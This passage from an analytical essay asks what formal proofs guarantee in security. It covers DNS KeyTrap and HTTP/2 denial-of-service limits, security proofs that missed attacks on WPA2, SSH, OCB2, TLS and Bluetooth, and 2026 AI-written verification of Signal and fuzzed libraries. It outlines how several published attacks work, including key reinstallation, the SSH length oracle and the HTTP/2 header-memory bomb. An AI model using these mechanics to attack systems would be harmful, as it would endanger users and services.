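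Each failed patch limited one part of the work per request but left another part unlimited. If the developers had tried to prove a limit on the total work, the proof would have failed at that part and shown them what they had missed.

### Being right, finishing and answering in time

The word "correct" can mean several properties, each of which needs its own proof. Let *h* be a program that handles requests, and let *Spec*(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is a permitted answer to request *x*.

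| Property | Formal statement | Can a resolver open to KeyTrap have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correctness | For all *x* and *y*: if *h* answers *x* with *y*, then *Spec*(*x*, *y*) | Yes |
| Termination | For every *x* there is a number *n* such that *h* finishes with *x* in at most *n* steps | Yes |
| Liveness | For every *x* and *t*: if *x* arrives at time *t*, then *h* answers it at some time *t′* ≥ *t* | Yes, if it keeps waiting requests and the attack ends |
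| Time bound | For every *x*: *h* answers within *T* seconds of receiving *x* | Not for a useful *T* |
| Memory bound | For every *x*: *h* uses at most *M* bytes on *x* | Yes |

Partial correctness is the weakest guarantee for availability, because a handler that loops forever is partially correct for any specification. In the same way, a program that never answers met the adding service's weak specification. Some proofs of functional correctness also establish termination, as seL4's does for kernel calls.

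Termination doesn't imply liveness, because a server may finish every request it starts but never start some of them. If it always takes the newest request first and new ones keep arriving fast enough, the oldest will wait forever.

Liveness doesn't imply a useful time bound either. BIND would have finished its checks after 16 hours, but common DNS programs stop waiting after about five seconds. A DNS message can't exceed 65,535 bytes, so there are finitely many possible replies, and if a resolver eventually finishes with each of them, there is a longest time it can take. Some *T* therefore exists, but a proof protects users only if it establishes a particular *T* that is short enough for them.

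### Proofs of liveness and of limits on time and memory

IronFleet, one of the three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, has a machine-checked liveness proof. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues verified a service that keeps identical copies of its state on several servers and a store that divides its data between servers. The service's liveness theorem guarantees that a client who keeps sending a request eventually receives a reply.

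The theorem needs assumptions, because no server can answer over a network that loses every packet. The proof for the divided store assumes a fair network, meaning one that eventually delivers a message if the sender keeps repeating it. The proof for the copied service assumes more. Enough servers must keep running without exhausting their memory, messages between them must eventually arrive within a fixed delay, and packets must eventually stop arriving faster than the servers can process them. An attacker who floods the servers breaks the last assumption, and the theorem then no longer guarantees a reply.

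Worst-case execution time analysis can set an upper limit on how long a program runs. The analyst finds the longest time each compiled instruction can take and the most times each loop can run, then calculates the slowest path through the program. A loop that runs at most 100 times, at 50 processor cycles each time, adds at most 5,000 cycles. Members of the seL4 team did this analysis for the kernel on ARM processors, and later used the kernel's proofs to bound loops and rule out impossible paths. The result depends on a model of the processor's timing, and it covers the kernel but not a resolver running on top of it.

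Limits on a program's memory use can also be proved. In 2014, researchers at Yale extended CompCert so that a proven limit on the memory used by nested function calls carries over from C code to the compiled program. Proven memory limits would have ruled out the crashes in Verdi's server and lean-zip's archive parser.

A resolver's developers could avoid the difficulties of processor timing by counting operations. They might prove that no request causes more than, say, 50 signature checks, 50 fingerprint calculations and 20 outgoing messages.

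Flaws published in 2026 suggest such a proof would be worth having. According to NLnet Labs' *CVE 2026 42923*, the release of Unbound that fixed KeyTrap also limited another kind of calculation, but one path through the code bypassed the limit until version 1.25.1. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists a loop in BIND that could resend messages without limit after certain server errors. ISC's *CVE-2026-11605* (2026) describes how BIND checked every signature in an answer, even when it didn't need them all, a flaw that ISC, which develops BIND, found in its own testing. A proof has to cover every path, so it would have failed until developers fixed all three flaws.

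### More valid requests than a machine can serve

A proof about a single machine cannot give it unlimited capacity. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and has proven limits on its time and memory use. If honest users send 1,000 a second and an attacker sends 9,000 equally valid ones, the server can answer only a tenth of the total. Unless it can distinguish the two groups, about 90% of honest requests fail.

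A proven limit still makes the attack harder. Before the patches, one KeyTrap request made Unbound do as much work as about two million ordinary requests. On a patched version, it used as much capacity as eight ordinary requests. An attacker who could once stop the resolver with one message now needs a steady flood, which takes more resources and is easier to notice.

HTTP/2, a protocol for fetching web pages, had a similar problem. It limits how many requests a client can have open at once, but a cancelled request no longer counts towards the limit. In 2023, attackers exploited this by sending requests and cancelling them immediately, a method called Rapid Reset. The server had already started work on each request, and the attackers could send another straight away.

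Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) reports a peak of just over 201 million requests a second from about 20,000 hijacked machines, or roughly 10,000 from each. Kiner and April (2023) recorded 398 million a second at Google, seven and a half times the largest attack it had blocked the year before. A server could follow the HTTP/2 standard perfectly and still fail to handle this much traffic.

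Operators can spread the load over many machines and disconnect clients that cancel too often. Such defences can also work against later attacks. In 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University published MadeYouReset, an attack that exploits cancellations sent by the server. Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *MadeYouReset* that Cloudflare's existing defences protected its customers.

### AI models can find these flaws too

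Language models are trained on the standards, the code and years of discussion about both, which should help them find rules that are dangerous in combination. *LAPRAD* (Aygun, Afek and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DNS with OpenAI's GPT-o1. The model arrived at KeyTrap in seven prompts, although its training data ended before the flaw became public. But the researchers knew about KeyTrap and chose which of the model's suggestions to pursue, so the model might not have found the flaw alone.

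The same method produced three attacks that the researchers describe as new. These fill a resolver's memory with useless signatures and cut its capacity to as little as 6%. They got past existing patches, which limited the number of records but not their total size.

In 2026, OpenAI's Codex found a denial-of-service attack on five major web servers. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* explains that the attack combines two techniques known for about ten years. HTTP/2 lets a client refer to an earlier header (a line of information about a request) with a single byte, but the server may set aside 70 to 4,000 bytes for each reference. The client can also delay the response so the server can't release the memory. One client could tie up 32 gigabytes of memory on two of the servers in about 20 seconds.

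A memory limit for each request would not have been enough to stop this. On average,

memory in use = requests per second × memory per request × seconds each request stays open.

A server that receives 100 requests a second and uses one megabyte for each needs 10 megabytes of memory if requests last a tenth of a second, but 6 gigabytes if an attacker can keep them open for a minute. To rule out memory exhaustion, a proof would have to show a limit on the total memory used by all open requests, or on both the memory each request uses and the time the server holds it.

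Calif blames the standard because five independent implementations had the same weakness. The standard's discussion of memory exhaustion mostly covers the size of the compression table, not how long a client can make the server hold memory. Unlike the KeyTrap patches, a limit on headers doesn't violate the standard, because HTTP lets a server refuse a request with too many. The developers of nginx released such a limit the day after they replied to Calif.

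AI-assisted searching has also brought resolver developers far more reports than they can easily handle, which they describe as a denial-of-service attack on their own teams. In *Brace for Upgrades*, Špaček, Lexis and colleagues (2026) count 11 published vulnerabilities in BIND by 20 May, compared with eight in all of 2025. Unbound went from three to 11, and PowerDNS and a related program from eight to 30. These totals include flaws other than denial of service. Fewer than 10% of the reports about BIND were valid.

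### How much does a stall matter?

A stall usually does less harm than a takeover. It doesn't by itself expose or alter data, and the service normally recovers once the attack stops. ISC rated the severity of its July flaw 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. For a small website, an hour offline may be only an annoyance.

In a hospital or a power grid, a late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. Doctors may need to know a patient's allergies before giving an urgent drug, and a controller may have only a fraction of a second to disconnect a faulty power line. The specification for such a controller needs a deadline, and the proof has to cover everything that could delay the controller. Designers can reduce the danger of traffic floods by keeping the controller off public networks and reserving processor time for it. seL4's newer real-time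 features can enforce such a reservation, although their proofs don't yet extend to the C code.

A stall can also help an attacker do greater harm by forging addresses. During a KeyTrap attack, operators could have restored service by turning off DNSSEC checks, but their resolvers would then no longer have detected forgeries. Heftrig and colleagues warn that attackers could provoke this deliberately.

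## WPA2, SSH and OCB2: how security proofs in cryptography have held up

DNSSEC depends on digital signatures, and cryptographers have been publishing security proofs for signature schemes for decades. Since the late 1990s, leading conferences have tended to reject new schemes that lack a proof. Attackers have therefore had far longer to test these proofs than proofs about software. But the two kinds of proof establish different things, so the cryptographic record needs careful interpretation.

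### Turning a forger into a problem-solver

Most security proofs in cryptography are reductions. The designer shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number.

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) illustrates this with a simple signature scheme. Alice publishes a function *f* that anyone can compute but only she can reverse. To sign a message *m*, she scrambles it into a number *h*(*m*) and finds the *s* for which *f*(*s*) = *h*(*m*). Anyone can check the signature *s* by computing *f*(*s*) and comparing it with *h*(*m*).

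Suppose a program can forge Alice's signatures. A solver who doesn't know her secret can use the program to reverse *f* at a given number *y*. The proof treats *h* as a random function whose values the program has to request, so the solver can choose them.

1. For most messages, the solver picks a random *s* and gives the forger *f*(*s*) as the value of *h*(*m*). The solver then knows the signature on that message and can supply it if the forger asks for an example.
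2. For one message, chosen at random, the solver gives *y* instead.
3. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the forgery is a number *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*, which is what the solver wanted.

If the forger requests *q* values, the solver chooses the right message with probability 1/*q*. A forger who succeeds with probability ε in time *t* therefore yields a solver who succeeds with probability ε′ = ε/*q* in about the same time.

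Dividing time by probability gives the average work per success. In general, a reduction establishes that

*t′*/ε′ ≤ *L* × *t*/ε,

where *L* is called the tightness gap. In this example *L* is about *q*. If solving the hard problem takes at least *W* steps per success, then breaking the scheme takes at least *W*/*L*. The proof is called tight if *L* is close to 1.

A large *L* can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. The early proofs for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had an *L* of at least *n*², where *n* is the total number of connections. With 2³⁰ users who each make 2¹⁵ connections, *n* is 2⁴⁵ and *L* is 2⁹⁰. If the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2³⁸ steps, or about 275 billion, which a computer performing a billion steps a second would finish in under five minutes.

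The proof doesn't rule out such an attack, but that doesn't mean one exists. To get the full 2¹²⁸ from the early proofs, websites would have had to lengthen a common type of key from 3,072 bits to more than 10,000. Cryptographers have since found much tighter proofs for TLS 1.3 by treating more of its functions as random.

Sometimes the gap corresponds to a real weakness. Koblitz and Menezes cite MQDSS, a signature scheme whose designers proved a reduction but did not allow for its gap when they set the key sizes. They intended forging a signature to take 2¹²⁸ steps, but in 2019 other researchers found a way to do it in 2⁹⁵.

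### Why more intelligence could still help the attacker

The theorem about the 64-bit adding service contains no terms for time or probability, so it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing time. It depends on a model of the machine, but not on any problem being computationally hard.

A reduction only sets a lower limit on the attacker's work, and that limit depends on *W*, which nobody has proven. Someone with unlimited time could still break almost any practical encryption scheme by trying every key. If an AI model discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, every reduction from factoring would remain valid, but the schemes based on factoring would be broken. The claim that unlimited intelligence is useless against a proven component therefore applies to proofs of software correctness, not to reductions.

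Koblitz and Menezes list 11 cases in which people found unexpected shortcuts for supposedly hard problems. In one, the designers of an encryption scheme claimed that breaking it would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps, but other researchers recovered private keys in 5 and 30 minutes for two of the proposed settings. In another, attackers needed only a few seconds to do what was claimed to take 2¹²⁸ steps. Most of these problems were new and devised for a particular scheme. Factoring has withstood much more study, which is good evidence that it is hard for people but weaker evidence that it would be hard for a much more capable AI.

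Verified code inherits this uncertainty, because a proof that libcrux computes ML-KEM correctly doesn't show that ML-KEM is hard to break. ML-KEM is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Advocates of lattice-based schemes point to a theorem that relates breaking them to the hardest cases of a lattice problem. According to Koblitz and Menezes, one analysis with reasonable key sizes found a tightness gap of 2⁵⁰⁴, so the theorem guaranteed nothing at those sizes. Confidence in these schemes rests mainly on years of failed attempts to break them.

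The two kinds of proof can be combined. Affeldt, Nowak and Yamada note that cryptographers write proofs about algorithms, not the programs that run on hardware. They used the proof system Coq to connect a reduction for a random number generator to a smartcard program in assembly language. An attacker can't exploit a difference between that program and the algorithm, but could still look for a faster way to solve the hard problem that the reduction relies on.

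### WPA2: the key stayed secret and the data did not

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes the protocol's two separate mechanisms: a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key, and the encryption of their data with that key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret, and the encryption also had a security proof.

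*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) presented an attack, known as KRACK, on the WPA2 handshake, which was then 14 years old. KRACK exploits how devices handle lost messages.

1. When the device receives the third message, it replies with the fourth. It then installs the key and sets a packet counter to zero.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point assumes that its own message was lost and sends it again.
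3. The device installs the same key a second time, which sets the counter back to zero.

The device now encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used. This is dangerous because the key and the counter together determine a string of bits that the device combines with the packet, so reusing a counter value with the same key repeats the string. Each encrypted bit is 1 if the corresponding bits of the string and the packet differ, and 0 if they match.

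Suppose the string is 1011 and the packet is 0110, so the encrypted packet is 1101. After the reset, the device uses 1011 again to encrypt a secret packet, 1100, and sends 0111. An attacker who knows the first packet can compare 0110 with 1101 to recover the string 1011, and then use it to turn 0111 back into 1100. Attackers often know some packets, because much network traffic is predictable.

The white paper on *Key Reinstallation Attacks* reports that with the encryption method CCMP, an attacker could decrypt packets, take over connections and insert malicious content into unencrypted web pages. With two other methods, TKIP and GCMP, the attacker could also forge packets directly. HTTPS adds its own encryption to web traffic, but the researchers warn on their site, KRACK Attacks, that attackers could bypass it in a worrying number of situations.

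KRACK doesn't contradict the 2005 theorem, because the attacker never learns the key. Vanhoef (2017) told an industry meeting that "proven secure" had meant that the negotiated key was secret. But the encryption is secure only if no counter value repeats under the same key. Nobody had proven that the handshake met this condition, and it didn't. An attempt to prove it with a model that included the counter would have failed at the repeated third message.

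### SSH: packets that arrive in pieces

People use SSH to log in to remote computers securely. In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved that slightly modified versions of its encryption are secure. In their model, the recipient gets each encrypted packet whole and returns either its contents or an error.

A real server receives a stream of bytes that can arrive in pieces of any size. Each SSH packet therefore begins with its length, which is encrypted like the rest. The server decrypts the length first, waits for that many bytes, and only then checks whether anyone has tampered with the packet.

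Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009) turned this into an attack. The attacker takes an encrypted block from earlier traffic and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block and reads its first 32 bits as the packet's length. The attacker sends more bytes, a few at a time, until the server reports an error. The number of bytes sent before the error reveals those 32 bits, and a simple correction turns them into 32 bits of the original text.

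The attack usually fails, because servers reject implausible lengths. The widely used OpenSSH accepted lengths of up to 2¹⁸, so a random 32-bit number had a 2¹⁸/2³², or 2⁻¹⁴, chance of passing. When a number passes this check, the attacker learns that its first 14 bits are essentially all zero. The length also had to fit a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which reduced the chance of recovering all 32 bits to 2⁻¹⁸, or one in 262,144. Each failure ends the connection, so the attack is most useful against software that reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time.

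The 2002 proof was mathematically valid, but its model did not include partly delivered packets. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, proved a different SSH encryption mode secure in a model closer to the real protocol. Servers still had to be updated, however. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* reports that an internet scan begun in late 2015 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack.

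### OCB2: a condition that nobody checked

OCB2 is a fast method for encrypting messages and detecting changes to them. Its designer published it in 2004 with a security proof that, unlike the proofs for WPA2 and SSH, was wrong. OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009.

OCB2 divides a message into blocks and scrambles each with a component called XEX\*, which also takes the block's position as an input. One of XEX\*'s two modes disguises both the input and the output of the underlying cipher. The other is faster because it disguises only the input. XEX\* is secure only if nobody uses both modes with the same position.

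OCB2 breaks this rule. It uses the faster mode on the last block of a message and the other mode on earlier blocks. The second block may be the last in one message but not in another, so an attacker can get results from both modes for the same position. OCB2's security proof relied on the theorem that XEX\* is secure without showing that OCB2 met the theorem's condition.

In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed that an attacker who knew almost all of one message and saw its encryption could forge another. They said at first that their attacks did not break OCB2's secrecy. Within weeks, in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, Iwata (2018) built on their work and a result by Bertram Poettering to recover secret text. The four researchers combined their findings in a 2019 paper.

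Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer, called the story "terrifying", though he noted that OCB2's designer had been recommending its successor, OCB3, for years, and that OCB3 seemed safe. The attack was simple enough that any specialist could probably have found it in the intervening 14 years. Inoue and Minematsu write that OCB2 was widely believed to be secure because of its proofs, so the proofs may have discouraged specialists from looking for attacks.

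### TLS and the record of success

The TLS protocol went through several rounds of proof and attack before version 1.3. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its encryption method was secure and assured users that existing implementations were safe. His model omitted padding, the filler added to make messages fit whole blocks, and attackers exploited it two years later. Designers changed the protocol, and in 2011 researchers proved the new method secure as long as nobody could tell why a message had been rejected. In 2013 attackers used tiny differences in response time to tell why messages had been rejected.

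Cryptographers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3, completed in 2018, while the protocol was still changing. Its designers also dropped the troublesome encryption method. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) covers both the full handshake and the shorter one for parties that already share a key.

The shorter handshake still had a flaw, which Drucker and Gueron found in March 2019. An attacker could send a device's own messages back to it. If the device used the same shared key as both client and server, it could complete the handshake with itself and treat the connection as one to its partner. Koblitz and Menezes report that two earlier analyses, one by hand and one automated, had missed this. The flaw affects an unusual way of using keys, not ordinary web browsing, so it is much less serious than the attacks on earlier versions.

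Successful attacks on widely used protocols with security proofs seem mostly to exploit things the proofs' models left out, as with WPA2, SSH and the older versions of TLS. OCB2 is an important exception, because its proof contained an error. But an error in a proof doesn't always mean that the scheme is weak. The 2004 proof for GCM, an encryption method that TLS 1.3 uses, had an error that nobody reported until 2012, yet GCM remains in use with corrected proofs.

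Koblitz and Menezes also list faulty proofs that Mridul Nandi and his co-authors found, and describe what happened to ten of them. Researchers fully repaired four of the proofs and repaired two more only by weakening the result or strengthening the assumptions. For another two, new attacks showed that the schemes were less secure than claimed, and the schemes in the last two were completely insecure. These ten aren't a random sample of published proofs, but they suggest that an error in a proof is a serious warning that the scheme may be less secure than claimed.

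### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticised security proofs since 2004. They object that words like "proven secure" suggest certainty to people who can't see the assumptions. They would prefer "argument", because people are more likely to question what they read if it is called that. They don't object to the proofs themselves, which they say can rule out some attacks and let testers concentrate on others.

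Koblitz and Menezes quote Victor Shoup, who wrote about two decades earlier that security proofs exclude "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined". Advocates of verified software make a very similar claim today. Koblitz and Menezes reply that history has proved Shoup wrong "again and again". Many of their examples are attacks outside a proof's model, which Shoup's claim arguably never covered, but such attacks can still expose people's data.

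Other cryptographers have objected. Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject proofs in cryptography for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes agree with him on this. Oded Goldreich credits rigorous proof with turning cryptography from an art into a science. He called Koblitz and Menezes's outlook "post-modern" and accused them of not believing in scientific progress, which they deny.

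One dispute between the two sides concerned HMAC, a common way of authenticating messages. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a proof for a close relative of HMAC and concluded that with one popular hash function it was secure for up to about 2⁶⁰ queries. His proof used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes argued that he therefore had to assume the hash function was secure even against attackers who are given such hints. Allowing for these attackers reduced the guarantee to at most 2³⁰ queries, which is too few to be useful.

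Bellare replied that this way of measuring security always includes such attackers, and that he had assumed readers knew this. So both sides accept the theorem but disagree about what it guarantees users. Koblitz and Menezes have the better case, since the figure of 2⁶⁰ doesn't follow from the theorem. But their argument doesn't show how to attack HMAC.

Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, two leading defenders of proofs, share the concern about quality. They wrote that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable". Authors often put proofs in appendices that conference reviewers don't have to read.

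### What carries over to software

Machine checking would have caught the error in OCB2. In a system like Lean, anyone who uses the theorem about XEX\* has to prove that the theorem's condition holds, and in OCB2 it doesn't. Machine checking would not have helped with WPA2 or SSH, because those proofs were valid.

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. Their owner then compares a six-digit number shown on both screens. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the method secure, but in his version the six digits depended on both coordinates, while real devices used only *x*. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could replace both *y* coordinates with zero without changing the digits. There was then a 25% chance that both devices would use zero as their secret key.

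| Scheme | Proof | Attack | What went wrong | Would machine checking have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 2002 | 2009 | The model had no partly delivered packets | No |
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | The proof used a theorem without meeting its condition | Yes |
| WPA2 | 2005 | 2017 | The model had no packet counter | No |
| Bluetooth pairing | 2009 | 2018 | The proof described a different protocol | Only if the proof covered the devices' own code |

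Proofs about software are less prone to two of these failures. A machine normally checks them, and the best ones, like seL4's, cover the binary that users run, so they can't describe a different program. They also have no tightness gap and don't depend on an unproven assumption that a problem is hard.

The lessons from WPA2 and SSH also apply to verified software. Both failures came from behaviour missing from the model, as did Spectre and Chapar's failure on duplicated packets. WPA2 also shows that proven components can be insecure when combined, because KRACK exploited a mismatch between two of them without contradicting either theorem.

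Extending a model to cover more of a real system is slow. Albrecht, Marekova and colleagues (2025) proved the security of the key exchange in the messaging service Telegram. They based their model on Telegram's specifications and the source code of its apps, and documented where it differs from the real system.

AI could make the older, handwritten proofs riskier to rely on. Cryptographers posted 1,251 papers to their main online archive in 2018, and a model that could follow the arguments might search thousands of papers for conditions that nobody had checked. Defenders could run the same search, and they could translate the proofs of widely used schemes into machine-checkable form. Once a scheme's proof had been translated and checked, attackers would gain nothing from searching it for another mistake like OCB2's unless the proof checker was faulty, though they could still look for a faster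 solution to the hard problem.

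## Signal and 123 open-source libraries: what a proof cost in 2026

The Bluetooth proof described a different protocol from the one in people's devices. A proof about the compiled program rules out that kind of mismatch, but seL4's took specialists many years. In autumn 2026, two AI companies announced such proofs for widely used software, and AI agents had written them in far less time. The two projects are the best evidence so far on premise 5, that a proof costs less than the losses it prevents and stays valid.

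### Signal's protocol, down to the machine instructions

Signal's protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system of agents, had verified the protocol's core protections.

Libnanews' *Signal* describes the two parts of the protocol that the theorems cover. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one is offline, using data that person left on a server earlier. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys. Someone who steals a key can't use it to recover earlier messages, and loses access to later ones once the two devices have exchanged fresh secrets. The theorems don't cover an intruder who keeps access to the phone and can steal each new key.

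The work had several stages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Agents first defined in Lean how the instructions of a 64-bit ARM processor behave, and how Linux runs a program. The team and its agents then wrote specifications for the cryptography, along with 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's design. Another 5.3 million lines connect that design to the instructions in the compiled program. (The summary on DeepMind's own page gives a lower total, "over three million lines".)

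The proof covers the binary, so users don't have to trust the compiler. This helps Signal, whose library libsignal is written in Rust. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers recently found a previously undisclosed bug in the Rust compiler. If such a bug broke one of the proven properties of Signal's program, the proof would fail.

The proof covers less than the headlines about "Signal" suggest. The binary was a small test program built around libsignal. It handles one-to-one sessions and messages, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains, and leaves out the rest of the library. The proof doesn't cover the app either, so an app could contain the proven component and still have added code that copies messages to a third party. The proof also relies on assumptions about what the basic cryptographic operations do,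 without verifying them. The decryption failures that Kobeissi traced in Signal show that errors at that level do reach users.

### Who checked the specifications

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and models drafted Signal's specifications together and that human experts reviewed every one. The agents also audited the finished work and flagged 1% of it for people to review again. The researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and most of their effort went into specifications.

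Anyone who relies on the result has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, which is only 0.4% of the Lean text. One reviewer working 40 hours a week would have to read more than 160 lines an hour to finish in the project's four weeks. The wrong constant in libcrux went unnoticed for 18 months in a definition three lines long.

The proportion is about the same in another AI-written proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 1.6 million lines of Rocq. To understand its general theorem, a reader needs to read 6,660 lines of definitions, plus a model of the processor and some libraries. Besides reading this material, the researchers ran test programs and compared the results with a reference implementation, which can reveal errors in the processor model.

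DeepMind tested its specifications by putting two old, repaired bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. These proofs establish that the specification forbids what the bugs allowed. A failed attempt to prove the code secure would be much weaker evidence, because it could fail just because the prover isn't good enough.

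Two bugs are a small sample, though. Even if the specifications excluded only 22% of Signal's past bugs, they would exclude both of two bugs picked at random about 5% of the time (0.22²). The researchers also knew about these bugs, which may have influenced what they specified. They found no new vulnerabilities in the code they verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

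### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The other project covered far more software but proved much less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a company that specialises in verification. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries. A fuzz test contains a short piece of code, the entry point, that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. Claude turned 239 of these entry points, in 123 libraries, into theorems of roughly this form:

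for every input of less than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a check that a programmer puts in the code. The number of possible inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them.

This specification is weak, but by Chlipala's argument it still rules out code injection through that entry point, because injected code could make the program crash. It does not rule out wrong answers or long delays. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, and so would a program that stalled for hours before exiting, as BIND did under the KeyTrap attack.

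The attempts to prove these theorems revealed hundreds of hidden bugs, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. In one decompressor, a counter could fall below zero and wrap around, the reverse of the overflow in the 32-bit adding service, which might let the program write outside its buffer. One library read outside its permitted memory if file operations happened in a certain order. Claude also found a flaw in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and a logic error that let a user bypass a restriction on loading files. It then repaired bugs and proved the repaired programs.

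Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, and fuzzers rarely try inputs that large. A theorem limited to inputs below 32 MB would not have exposed the bug either, because it would have been true of the faulty decoder.

The proofs, which Rocq checked, cover RISC-V machine code for single-threaded programs running on a model of Linux. Each program is statically linked, so one file contains all the libraries it needs. Most servers use x86 or ARM processors, and many applications run several threads and often call library functions that no fuzz test covers. Premise 1 therefore fails for most users of these libraries, because they run different binaries from the ones the theorems cover. The proofs are still good indirect evidence for those users. A memory error in C source code usually affects every processor, so an error that the proof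 rules out on RISC-V is much less likely on x86.

### What the sceptics say

Will Wilson of Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, points out that people find bugs in programs after their developers have verified them. This happened with lean-zip and the three distributed systems. Such bugs don't disprove the theorems, but they are a reason not to tell customers that a whole product is "verified".

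June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on the seL4 proofs, warn that specifications written by AI can give false confidence. A model can make the same mistake about a program's purpose in both the specification and the code, and the checker will still accept the proof. Experts reviewed Signal's specifications. The library proofs avoided most of the danger by starting from existing tests and the uncontroversial rule that programs shouldn't crash.

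Neither safeguard exists when a developer asks a model to do everything. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 describe a set of software components in Lean, and got 16 proposed repairs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose firm sells verification, accept that the bugs were real and call the method an excellent way to find more. But they argue that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

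A proof can leave users worse off than no proof if it gives them false confidence. If a hospital stopped testing its records system after hearing that AI had proven it correct, a bug that the specification missed would last longer than if testing had continued.

### What the proofs cost

Two of the three comparisons below rest on somebody's judgement of how long the work would take people.

| Work | Without AI | With AI |
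|---|---|---|
| An earlier, smaller Signal proof | Five months for three people | Half a day, under $500 |
| A safety check in the programming language Move | 5–6 months (estimate) | 27 working days |
| Signal's core protocol, down to the binary | Years (DeepMind's description) | Four weeks |

The earlier Signal result comes from researcher Chuyue Sun. At the $200,000 per person-year assumed for seL4, three people cost $250,000 over five months, so AI cut the cost by a factor of about 500. But that figure doesn't apply to a proof like DeepMind's. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said earlier verification had concentrated on smaller portions of the code, ETV Bharat reports. The saving would be smaller if the three people had to work out a specification that the AI could then reuse.

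The Move proof, which Lean presented in June, is perhaps a better guide to work that an expert still has to direct. AI saved a factor of four or five on that proof.

DeepMind did the Signal work for free and has not disclosed its cost. The work took four weeks, but we can infer little from that about how many people or how much computing it required. The researchers also acknowledged that earlier work by the Signal Foundation had sped up their own. Some of that earlier work may have come from Signal Shot, a public project by Signal, Lean's developers and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the protocol and its Rust code.

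For the 123 libraries, we can at least estimate the cost of writing the text of the proofs. They total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). If a line takes 15 tokens and a million tokens cost $125, as in AISI's test of Mythos Preview, writing all the proofs once would cost about $340,000, or $2,700 per library. A cheaper model would lower that figure, but failed attempts and rereading would raise it, perhaps many times over.

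### Why a proof is seldom a one-time cost

A theorem about a particular binary stays true as long as its assumptions do, so developers can run that binary for 20 years without paying for another proof. But they seldom leave a program unchanged for that long, and each new version needs its own proof.

Proofs about binaries may be especially sensitive to change. A new compiler version can rearrange the machine instructions even if the source code hasn't changed, and a proof that refers to particular instructions or addresses will then need repair. seL4's developers reduced this problem by proving most properties about the C code and using an automatic tool to connect that code to the binary.

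Proof tools change as well. AdaCore, which sells tools for verifying programs in the languages Ada and SPARK, has described a proof that newer tools no longer accepted. Such failures often happen because many tools search for a proof again on each run, usually with a time limit, instead of storing the finished one. A new version may search in a different order and reach the limit before it finds the proof.

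Such a failure doesn't make a program already in use any less safe, but its developers must either keep the old tools and miss any fixes to errors in them, or move to the new tools and repair the proof. Storing finished proofs, as Lean's users can, avoids much of this work for code that hasn't changed, but it doesn't help with the next version of the program.

### When does a proof pay for itself?

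Let *F* be the cost of the first proof, including the specification and its review. Let *m* be the average cost of repairing the proof after a change, *n* the number of changes while the software is in use, and *B* the losses and patching costs that the proof avoids over the same period. The proof pays for itself if

*F* + *mn* < *B*.

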